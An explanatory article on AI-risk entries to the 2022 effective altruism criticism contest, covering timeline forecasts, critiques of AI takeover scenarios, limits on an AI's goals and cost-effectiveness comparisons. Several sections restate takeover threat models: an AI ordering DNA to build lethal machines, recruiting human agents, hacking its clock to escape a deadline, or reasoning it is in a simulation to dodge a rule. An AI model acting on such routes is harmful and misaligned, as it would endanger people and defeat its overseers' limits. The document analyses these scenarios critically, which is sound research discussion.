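# Entries to the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest that questioned AI timelines and the priority of AI risk

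## The 2022 contest and its AI-risk entries

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and then act on them. In *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (2025), Bob Jacobs, a former insider, names global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk among its causes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. These causes compete for the same donors and careers, so members put a lot of effort into comparing them, much of it in public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

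By 2022 many members ranked AI above every other cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published influential estimates of the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave AI with goals at odds with human ones about 10%, and climate change about 0.1%. Ember (2022), in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, traces the AI figure mainly to a survey in which AI researchers, on average, put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord then argued that humanity could lose control of its future to systems much more intelligent than itself. Many members also held to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

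### Four claims behind the ranking

The case for putting AI risk first depends on four claims: that transformative AI may come soon, that it could cause a catastrophe, that work done now can reduce the danger, and that this work does more good than anything else the same money could buy. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The first three behave roughly like factors in a product:

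value of extra work ≈ P(transformative AI comes soon) × P(catastrophe, if it comes) × share of the danger that the work removes × what a catastrophe would destroy

The fourth claim compares the result with the same calculation for, say, malaria nets or pandemic preparedness. Ord's 10% is roughly the product of the first two factors, with "soon" extended to mean within a century.

A critic who persuades readers that the 10% should be 1% has made a large correction, but the risk from AI is still ten times Ord's figure for climate change. AI still ranks higher unless the same amount of money removes much more climate risk than AI risk. A critic can overturn the ranking without disputing the odds of catastrophe by showing that nobody yet knows how to do useful safety work, or that the last factor, the value of the future, is much smaller than longtermists suppose.

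### Rules, money and judging

*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) opened the competition on 1 June 2022 and set a deadline of 1 September. Work published since a first notice on 25 March was also eligible. The organisers asked for criticism of EA theory or practice, including "red teaming", which means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or belief, regardless of one's own view of it. They thought too little of this work was being done, and they worried that people in a growing movement might defer too much to each other, adopting beliefs because others held them without checking the reasons.

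The contest's money came through the regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped to run the contest. The organisers set aside $100,000 for prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They offered a further $100,000, which nobody won, for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly.

Judges were to ask how far an entry had made them change their minds about something important. A marked gain or loss of confidence counted as a change of mind. Vaintrob and colleagues then listed seven virtues that the judges would look out for:

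- a critical or questioning stance, even if the author ended up agreeing with the work under examination;
- an issue that matters for the movement's ability to do good;
- where possible, a specific and realistic action or change of belief;
- openness about the author's expertise, confidence and data;
- awareness of existing replies;
- new arguments, or familiar ones in a new form;
- a focus on a few particular texts, choices or claims.

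No entry had to show all seven. No judge could veto a winner, and at least two judges would read every entry.

The contest received 341 submissions, 105 of them through a web form. The organisers disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cut-off, and about 60 became finalists. On 1 October 2022 the organisers announced $120,000 in prizes for 31 entries: a total of $65,000 for the top four, $5,000 each for seven runners-up and $1,000 each for twenty honourable mentions.

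Fewer panellists scored each entry than the prize money might suggest. The panel cast nearly 800 votes on 341 entries. Two votes per entry account for 682 of those, and the eleven top and second prizewinners got at least four each, so about two-thirds or more of the entries can have had no more than two. Two panellists together gave more than a quarter of all the scores. Some honourable mentions were based on only two scores, and the organisers warned readers not to take those prizes as a strong endorsement.

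The organisers did not publish the list of finalists because they had not vetted the entries enough to give them that prominence. Nobody outside the panel can therefore tell whether an AI entry without a prize missed by one judge's score or was rejected at once. At least one near miss is on record, an essay unrelated to AI. It warned that EA's reliance on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, created conflicts of interest. A panellist later named it among the entries without a prize that deserved attention.

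### The ten entries

Ten entries bear most directly on the four claims. Two concern the biological anchors report, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution. Its highest estimate, the evolution anchor, covers all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. Other entries discuss takeover scenarios (accounts of how AI systems could take control from humans against their will), outer alignment (the problem of specifying a goal for an AI that matches what people want), or the value of the future. The last four in the table are about whom and what to trust.

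The karma and comment counts come from a 17 June 2026 copy of the Effective Altruism Forum's tag page for the *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022). Karma is the Forum's score for a post, made up of readers' weighted votes.

| Entry | Main claim | Prize | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lin, "Biological Anchors external review" | Central assumptions of Cotra's forecast lack support | $20,000 | not listed | not listed |
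| Nuño Sempere, "A concern about the 'evolutionary anchor'" | The evolution anchor may fail as an upper limit on the computation needed | none | 75 | 40 |
| James Fodor, "A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios" | Prominent takeover scenarios are poorly supported | none | 53 | 4 |
| titotal, "Chaining the evil genie" | Outer alignment is probably easy | none | 40 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland, "Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people" | Putting existential risks first may depend on valuing people not yet born | $1,000 | 182 | 38 |
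| David Thorstad, "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" | High estimates of risk lower the value of reducing it, unless the danger soon passes | $1,000 | 177 | 67 |
| Ben Garfinkel, "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" | People should defer less to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk | none | 285 | 194 |
| Haydn Belfield, "Are you really in a race?" | Well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves that they are in an arms race | $5,000 | 489 | 44 |
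| Ember, "The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims" | Predictions of AI apocalypse resemble religious ones, so climate change should rank higher | none | 25 | 35 |
| fergusq, "Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion" | The way people discuss AI risk gives grounds for distrust | none | 43 | 9 |

Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk and a piece titled "Red-teaming existential risk from AI" are also part of the wider debate, but they do not count as entries because neither appears on the tag page or among the winners.

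Four of the ten entries won prizes totaling $27,000, a little under a quarter of the prize money. Prizes corresponded only loosely to attention. Garfinkel's post drew 194 comments, more than the posts by Belfield, Lifland and Thorstad combined, but won nothing. Lin submitted her review outside the Forum and won $20,000. When the results came out, a reader who admired it asked whether anyone had posted it where people could discuss it. Among winners on other subjects, Lukas Gloor's essay on population ethics won $20,000 but has only 82 karma, and Toby Crisford's essay on anthropic reasoning won $5,000 but has 49.

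The mismatch is only partial. Belfield's post has the highest karma on the tag page and won a second prize. Except for Garfinkel's, every AI entry the panel passed over has less karma than every winner in the table whose karma the page lists. The prizes may have contributed to this gap, since the 2026 figures include votes from people who read the posts after the results. Comment counts are even harder to interpret. A post about a famous person's track record probably attracts argument whatever its merits, and Ember's entry drew 35 comments with only 25 karma. One panellist later recommended Fodor's critique, which won no prize, and shared its scepticism.

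### Whether the contest invited real criticism

Six weeks after the announcement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered an essay criticizing the contest itself. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought made up EA's working framework, including utilitarianism, quantification, distributing money through grant applications, and the duty to plan one's life around impact. He argued that the contest invited people to improve the movement's tactics, and to some extent its strategy, while signalling that they should not challenge the framework.

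His evidence was a close reading of the rules. The organisers began with an excellent question, whether an entry had changed a judge's mind, but then added seven virtues they would also look for. Mowshowitz thought the virtues were unnecessary, because judges asking the first question would already reward any that helped to change minds, and including the others would reward something other than changing minds. He objected most to the request for constructive proposals. He argued that finding the flaws in a plan is a different job from fixing them, and that people who must offer a solution with every problem will not mention the problems they cannot solve. He also noticed that much of the organisers' definition of "critical" assured authors that they could end up agreeing with their target, and that the panel consisted of EA insiders. He recommended judging entries only on whether they changed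 minds and bringing in people from outside.

Much of this objection rests on tone, as Mowshowitz admitted, and a literal reading answers some of it. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that entrants could simply point out where something goes wrong, and they welcomed people with no connection to the movement. The objection also applies less to the AI entries than one might expect, because existential risk, though on the list of 21 assumptions, was one of the few that Mowshowitz warmly endorsed. The rules do seem to favor Lin, who tested the assumptions of a single report, over Ember, who distrusted a whole class of predictions. But Belfield argued from the history of nuclear weapons and won $5,000 even though the panel found his suggestions vague, so the judges did not apply the list mechanically.

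The panel gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention and $1,000. It liked his list of 21 assumptions as a starting point for discussion, but disliked the entry's length and marked him down for offering few recommendations that people in EA could act on, a standard he had criticized. Many panellists disagreed with his claims, including the list. All of them had a conflict of interest because the entry criticized their own contest, and at least one withdrew from the decision.

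The organisers had a better answer, which was that they had banned vetoes. They said that choosing only entries that satisfied everybody would have favoured uncontroversial work, so they let some entries win with the support of a few strong advocates. This protects a divisive essay only if somebody on the panel is willing to champion it, so it does not fully answer the point about insiders. The panel was divided here too. One member broadly agreed with Mowshowitz and would have framed the contest differently. Another, who had read 170 entries, thought that fundamental criticism rarely changes people's minds when they read it, but influences them over several years. If that is right, a panel with one month to decide would have struggled to recognise such criticism under any rules.

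Later versions of the complaint were blunter. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had pressed senior figures to change how EA distributes money and power, said that EAs "patted themselves on the back for running an essay competition" and left everything that mattered as it was. Vandaele (2025) shared Jacobs's essay on the Forum in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, and a commenter called Yarrow went through the summaries of the 31 winners and counted four as criticism of effective altruism. Yarrow meant criticism that a sceptical outsider might write, or that might make a member think of leaving, and did not judge the quality of the other 27.

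None of the AI entries is among Yarrow's four, but this matters less for the ranking of causes than it sounds, because a donor can accept every founding idea of the movement and still move money out of AI safety after losing confidence in one forecast. The largest prize for any AI entry went to a review of such a forecast.

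## Two entries against the leading forecast of AI timelines

Cotra wrote the biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety and wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive. The report addresses a narrower question by estimating when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this approach as treating computation as the key bottleneck to progress.

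### From a brain to a date

Cotra began with the human brain, which she put at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she allowed a transformative model ten times as much. Judging by existing neural networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then estimated the cost of training with a formula:

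training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model does per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, where α is about 0.8. H is the "horizon length", the number of seconds of experience in each example. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning whether a business plan was good might take years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her central estimates run from about 10^31 FLOP with short horizons to about 10^38 with long ones.

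She added three other comparisons and gave every hypothesis a weight. Each figure below is the middle of a very wide distribution.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
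| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since they appeared | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | above 10^41 | 10% |

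Cotra trimmed the low end of her range for the computation needed to build a transformative model. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP, and she reasoned that if that much were enough, some company would already have built such a model.

The remaining steps turn FLOP into years. As Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors*, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She assumed spending on the largest training run would rise from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of a large country's GDP.

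Suppose the requirement is 10^33 FLOP. In 2020 that would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. If price and requirement both halve every 2.5 years, each will have halved eight times by 2040, reducing the cost to about $150 billion. The spending path reaches roughly $180 billion that year, so the model becomes affordable around 2040. Cotra did this calculation for the whole range of requirements and added up, for each year, the weighted probability that the money would suffice. She got 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median falls later than 2040 partly because 35% of the weight is on the last three rows of the table. She assumed that in the "none of these" case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

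All of this depends on whether researchers with enough computation could build a transformative model within a few years of trying, using architectures like those of 2020. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Cotra admitted that her model would be of little use to anyone who thought this unlikely.

### The evolution anchor

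Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed 10^21 of them alive at any moment, each doing about 10^4 FLOP per second:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out larger animals matters less than one might expect, because all seven billion humans together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were far fewer humans for nearly all of history.

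Cotra had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other and gave it only 10% of the weight, but many readers valued it as an upper bound. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers with the same amount of computation should do at least as well, and 10^41 FLOP therefore looks like the most they would need. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended this reading of the report in the essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper bound is useful against sceptics because even those who doubt every detail about neural networks still have to explain why as much computation as evolution used would not be enough.

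Cotra herself thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. By her figures, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, since populations grew to whatever size the food supply allowed and survival often depended on luck. She could see a case for lowering the 90% to 75%, but not to 50% or less.

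### Jennifer Lin's two gaps

Lin wrote her prize-winning review in April 2022. She first argued that nobody had given a good positive reason to expect the architectures of the time to scale up to transformative AI. Cotra had pointed to the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a large enough feedforward network (one that passes information from input to output without loops) can represent practically any function, including whatever a transformative model computes. Lin replied that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and that training may never find it.

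She took her example from a mathematical theory of feedforward networks by Roberts and colleagues. If the theory is right, training such a network amounts approximately to fitting a linear model: the network computes many features of its input and learns how much weight to give each. This was a big improvement on older methods, which required people to design the features by hand. But it is still a kind of regression, which is a limited form of computation and has, for instance, no memory for intermediate results. Lin illustrated the limit with addition. A feedforward network trained to add numbers with a certain number of digits does not learn to add numbers with one more digit. The rule for carrying is short, and a large network could easily represent it, but the network does not learn it from training.

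Lin's second argument was about the evolution anchor. Rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, something like bodies to connect simulated brains to it, and a set of possible brain designs to search. She did not expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, though it might account for much of the cost. She was more worried about the set of designs, because brains have loops as well as one-way connections, their wiring changes during life, and their cells follow more complicated rules than the units of a neural network. Ahuja and Schmidt quote her as saying that evolution's search space seems much larger than that of 2020 algorithms, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify".

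If the set is too narrow, it may contain no design that works, and if it is too wide, a search may fail even with far more than 10^41 FLOP. Lin suggested that someone first define the set and then calculate how much computation it would take to search it, if necessary by trying everything on a grid. Until somebody does that, 10^41 FLOP describes how much computation one historical process used, but it doesn't limit how much an engineer would need.

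The contest judges admired how clearly Lin wrote about a technical subject and how openly she stated her own confusions. They thought she had identified where the forecast was most likely to have gone wrong, if it was misleading. One panellist became less convinced that the evolution anchor was a good reason to expect transformative AI by 2100. But the judges complained that she concentrated on which of Cotra's arguments could be made watertight and said little about how likely it was that small extensions of existing architectures would be enough. People who have to plan now need some answer to that question, even if no argument settles it.

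A commenter called Charles made a similar point but was less polite about the method. He wrote that by the time anyone can write down the design of a transformative model, somebody will be running it, so waiting for the design is like waiting to see an epidemic before preparing for one. He also objected to the technical example, a result about feedforward networks. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, were already an old technology and could do things that feedforward networks could not. He asked why the result should restrict recurrent networks or transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

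Lin agreed completely that the result did not carry over, and said she had not claimed it did. She had wanted to show that the approximation theorem was not evidence for scaling, and to illustrate how one might prove that some other architecture would not scale, if a comparable theory of it existed. This is a fair defence, but it leaves her first argument weaker than the example makes it look. The argument removes one reason for optimism about scaling but gives no reason for pessimism about the architectures people were using.

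When Lin reposted the review, another commenter said the dispute came down to the probability that the brain depends on some special ingredient outside the range of current algorithms. Lin seemed to put it near 50% and Cotra near 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted this description. She said her point was that this probability was a free parameter, and that the rest of Cotra's calculation would hardly sway anyone who set it high.

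### Nuño Sempere and the missing world

Sempere, a forecaster, accepted the idea of an evolutionary ceiling but disputed Cotra's calculation of it. Cotra had counted only the computation inside neurons, but a rerun of evolution would also have to compute the stimuli that neurons respond to. Similarly, training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, requires something to keep track of the board.

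Sempere did not know how large the correction was. His low example was the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. His high example was a planet simulated as finely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere, for which he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather computer running at 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Even the weather computer, running for 10^16 seconds, would add only about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^41 anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt did a similar calculation with Minecraft and an older atmospheric simulation and also left the anchor at 10^41. The correction would matter only if the world were simulated in much more detail than in Sempere's examples.

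One commenter calculated that adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second to the anchor to simulate the environment would barely change Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, as much as a high-end graphics card provides. Giving every worm its own graphics processor would raise the total about ten-million-fold, but the commenter doubted that the worms' surroundings mattered that much. Others objected that simulated worlds may not become more efficient to run as quickly as machine learning does, and that creatures that affect one another have to be simulated in step, which could make the run impossibly slow however many processors it had.

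A commenter quoted a passage showing that Cotra had considered the environment. She assumed that running the model would take much more computation than running its surroundings, since supplying text takes almost none and game-playing programs used about as much as the games. She called this likely but said she was not confident. Sempere thought this reasonable in a long report but too weak for the people who were using the anchor as a bound. He recommended only a small change of mind for most readers, between 0.1% and 10% towards later dates.

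Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt set out in 2023 to improve on his estimate, spent about twenty hours on the cost of the environment, and gave up. Nobody could say how detailed a world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it. They collected other people's estimates instead:

- A blogger called meanderingmoose simulated every atom. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million for all other life and the surroundings and by 10^16 seconds, gives 10^60 FLOP. This allows one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt considered far too low, and they found no justification for the factor of a million.
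- Ege Erdil used thermodynamics. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that played no part in evolution, Erdil arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.
- Erdil also considered luck. Only creatures on planets where intelligence evolved can ask how hard it was, so Earth's history may have been unusually quick. He thought this could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million, to 10^47.

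In an unpolished draft, Ahuja and Schmidt then replaced Erdil's physical minimum with the efficiency of a real brain or body and got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their result is a useful check on her count of neural activity, but it does not answer Sempere, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Serious estimates ranged from 10^40 to 10^60, so the anchor was a much less certain upper bound than some of its users believed.

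### What happened to the forecast

Progress since 2020 has been much faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

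They were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when they had expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be quicker on a narrow test with a clear score than towards transformative AI. The actual rate corresponds to a halving in under eight months, so even the unadjusted figure was too slow. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover. Davidson's model gives 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones.

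Evidence from late 2026 also makes it harder to believe that useful long tasks need decades more hardware. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Time horizons are a different quantity from Cotra's H, which concerns training.

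The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense is a still larger development and has not arrived, so her median of 2052 is not yet strictly wrong, though few people who follow the evidence would defend it.

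Lin's first argument holds up rather well as a criticism of Cotra, though its prediction has fared badly. Cotra did lack a good reason to be confident that the architectures of 2020 would scale, and the approximation theorem did not provide one. But they have scaled a long way, and Alexander finds no change since then large enough to count as a new paradigm. The nearest candidate is test-time compute, which arrived around 2024 and lets models use more computation on a problem before they answer. In her example, Lin had complained that regression leaves no room for memory or work in stages, but a model that writes out its reasoning has some of both. The limitation may well have been real, but if so, researchers got around it without abandoning the architecture.

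Events have not tested her second argument, or Sempere's. Starting from Alexander's 10^23 FLOP for the largest model of 2020, six years of 10.7-fold annual growth gives roughly 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, twelve orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor of 10^41. If the AI Futures Project is right, the decisive systems will arrive at around 10^30 or 10^31, close to Cotra's short-horizon estimate, and it will no longer matter whether 10^41 was a true ceiling. Both critics were still right that the argument for that ceiling was incomplete.

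On present evidence, readers should not have moved their dates later. Losing an upper bound makes very late dates less implausible, but it is not evidence against early ones. Doubt about existing architectures does not favour late dates either. Lin thought that transformative AI would probably need a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, and could imagine the breakthroughs taking much more than thirty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra had neglected paradigm shifts, but concluded that AI would come sooner than she expected. Lin and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast people make discoveries, which their shared objection does not address.

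Sempere asked for so small a change that his readers lost little by following him. The evolution anchor could not have moved the median far anyway, since Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days leaves the model's estimate almost unchanged. The estimate depended far more on the rate of algorithmic progress, which neither Lin's two arguments nor Sempere's addressed. Outside the contest, the blogger Nostalgebraist remarked on how thin the evidence for that rate was, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the assumed rate was too slow. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent the least time on this input of her four main ones.

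## Entries doubting AI takeover, the value of safety work and its priority

Short timelines are alarming only if transformative AI could cause a catastrophe. James Fodor's "A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios" examined three 2022 accounts of how that might happen: Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Fodor thought EAs had argued at length about when AI would arrive and how to value future lives, but had given much less thought to how a takeover would work in practice.

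### Science, weapons and followers

The three texts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better. Fodor complained that they assumed, with little argument, that such a system could do science very fast, turn the science into weapons, and get large numbers of people to work for it.

Karnofsky and Cotra expected copies of an AI to do research that would lead to better AIs and more copies, which would then do more research. This works only if a shortage of clever researchers is holding science back. Fodor doubted that it is, because the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years with no obvious acceleration in progress, and many fields are short of good data instead. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge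 of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Fodor could not see how an artificial scientist would practise research against itself.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. These form a microscopic factory, which builds airborne machines that kill everyone. Fodor replied that new weapons need special materials, precise manufacturing and many rounds of testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor argued that an AI that meant to kill humanity with an artificial germ would want to be sure it worked the first time, so it would have to experiment on living things, including people.

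Fodor also thought that an AI would struggle to recruit followers. Napoleon and Hitler relied heavily on personal presence, which is hard to convey through a screen. A human front man could desert the AI, and governments could freeze its money. It was also unclear how an AI would learn to manage people.

A commenter who strongly disagreed with Fodor's conclusions had a convincing answer to this last point. Future systems would probably train on the whole internet and talk to millions of people, which is roughly how companies later built their chatbots. The commenter's answer on weapons was more speculative. Speedrunners finish video games far sooner than merely good players, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might likewise need far fewer experiments. It would also need to succeed with only one of many possible technologies. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of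 tiny machines to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fodor might say three to ten years, which would mean they disagreed less than it seemed.

Another reader accepted that major technologies are hard to develop in secret, but pointed out that AI would also speed up collecting evidence and building tools. A third thought better simulations of atoms could replace many experiments, since the physical laws are known and the hard part is approximating them.

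Fodor's examples are good evidence against a takeover within months, but weaker evidence against any takeover at all, because a delay protects people only if they notice the danger and respond. Karnofsky's scenario requires only a huge population of AIs with roughly human abilities. If companies had already put these AIs to work in research and industry, the AIs could spend years on a weapon without starting from nothing. METR's recent results do not settle the question either, because Fodor was writing about laboratories and factories, while METR's tasks are mostly software, where an AI can often test its work in seconds.

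The panellist who recommended the entry, despite its lack of a prize, also found the takeover stories too hasty.

### Setting limits on an AI's goal

The next question is tractability, or how much of the problem extra work or money would solve. Introductions to AI risk often describe a machine that kills everyone to make more paperclips. A newcomer suggests adding a rule, somebody finds a loophole, and after a few rounds they both give up. In *Chaining the evil genie*, titotal (2022) thought that they give up too soon because they assume the chance of a takeover stays high however many rules anyone adds. If each rule lowers that chance, even from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, they are debugging the goal and should carry on.

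The argument is that an unrestricted AI would need some level of ability X to take over the world, and an AI operating within a given set of limits would need a higher level Y. Well-chosen limits can raise Y considerably, and less capable AIs are easier to build, so early AGI will probably fall short of Y. The limits can also work without making takeover impossible, because takeover is only a means to an end. The AI will choose another route if takeover is harder or would lose it more than it gains.

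titotal proposed three kinds of limit. A cap on the goal removes the reward for making a million-and-first paperclip. A deadline prevents the AI from hiding for twenty years while it gains power. The third is a counter that cancels all reward once the AI has caused a human death, and that no number of lives saved can reset. Conquering humanity is hard, and doing it without a single fatal accident is much harder. Combining these ideas gives a goal such as making at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening anybody's life by more than ten years.

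A commenter called Mauricio objected that such an AI would be safe mainly because it was not very capable, and that tight limits would prevent the long-term, large-scale planning that companies want from AI. titotal replied that loose limits also help. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly restrict a manufacturer, but titotal estimated that it would make a takeover about 50 orders of magnitude less attractive to the AI.

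Lumpyproletariat, another commenter, argued that limits designed by the same people tend to fail together. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of being breached, adding a wall of blue bricks does not reduce the chance to 25%, because whatever gets through one will probably get through the other. titotal replied that nobody could conquer medieval France in one second, and that humans, unlike the French, would be building the invader's brain. A short enough deadline would still constrain an AI despite Lumpyproletariat's objection, but a deadline of a year would constrain it much less.

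titotal's entry covers only outer alignment. It leaves open the problem of inner alignment, which is getting an AI to adopt the goal its designers specify. titotal gave the example of an AI that hacks its clock to escape a deadline.

A related weakness of the death counter is that it works only if the AI recognises that it has probably killed somebody. An AI that believes it is in a simulation will conclude that nobody has died. Even if writing a good rule is as easy as titotal supposed, the designers would still have to get the AI to recognise when the rule applies.

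titotal also did not claim that such an AI would be safe in the ordinary sense. Killing many people by accident is far easier than killing everyone, so limits strong enough to prevent extinction might still allow serious accidents.

### Governments that refuse

titotal also conceded that one developer's safe AI achieves little if somebody else builds an unsafe one, and suggested using the safe AI to hunt down the others in their infancy. Those others might well belong to a foreign company or government. A contributor called HTC discussed the general problem in *What if states don’t listen?* (2022), an entry mostly about biological risks.

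HTC gave four reasons why a state might fail to act on an existential risk: it might lack an understanding of the danger, the means to deal with it or an incentive to do so, or it might refuse. EAs could respond to the first three with research, technical help and lobbying, but they had almost nothing for outright refusal. Between 2005 and 2007 Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, 81% of them fatal, yet its government stopped scientists from sharing samples with foreign laboratories. A state could similarly host dangerous AI research that other countries had banned.

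HTC wanted more research on when other countries may override a state's sovereignty, and suggested a United Nations unit that could send inspectors anywhere. HTC answered the objection that great powers would ignore the unit by pointing out that the United States had lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization, and China a third, and that both generally respected the rulings. This is only modest support, because a country that accepts limits on AI may think it is giving up its security, not just money as in a trade case. The entry's only commenter found the topic important and neglected but feared that little could be done, and called HTC's answers to that worry hand-wavy.

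HTC's point has become more relevant to AI since then. A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at about 45% if perhaps ten people inside each AI company try to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since reduced his estimate of the difference. Even so, if he is roughly right, much of the possible reduction in risk depends on states agreeing to act, which grants for technical research do not directly bring about.

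### The cost of saving a life

Even useful safety work has to compete with other causes. Several writers had argued in 2022 that EAs could make the case for prioritizing existential risk without mentioning longtermism, since an AI catastrophe might kill people who are alive today. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested this by estimating the cost of saving one life if only they count.

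| Type of work | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 0.01%) | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% risk × 1% of it removed) | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as global health | $450, in human-life equivalents |
| Biological risk | $104,167 on a conservative estimate, adjusted to an optimistic one | $1,000 |
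| Nuclear war | $25 billion ÷ (5 billion deaths × 40% risk × 1% of it removed) | $1,250 |
| Global health | Estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell | $4,500 |

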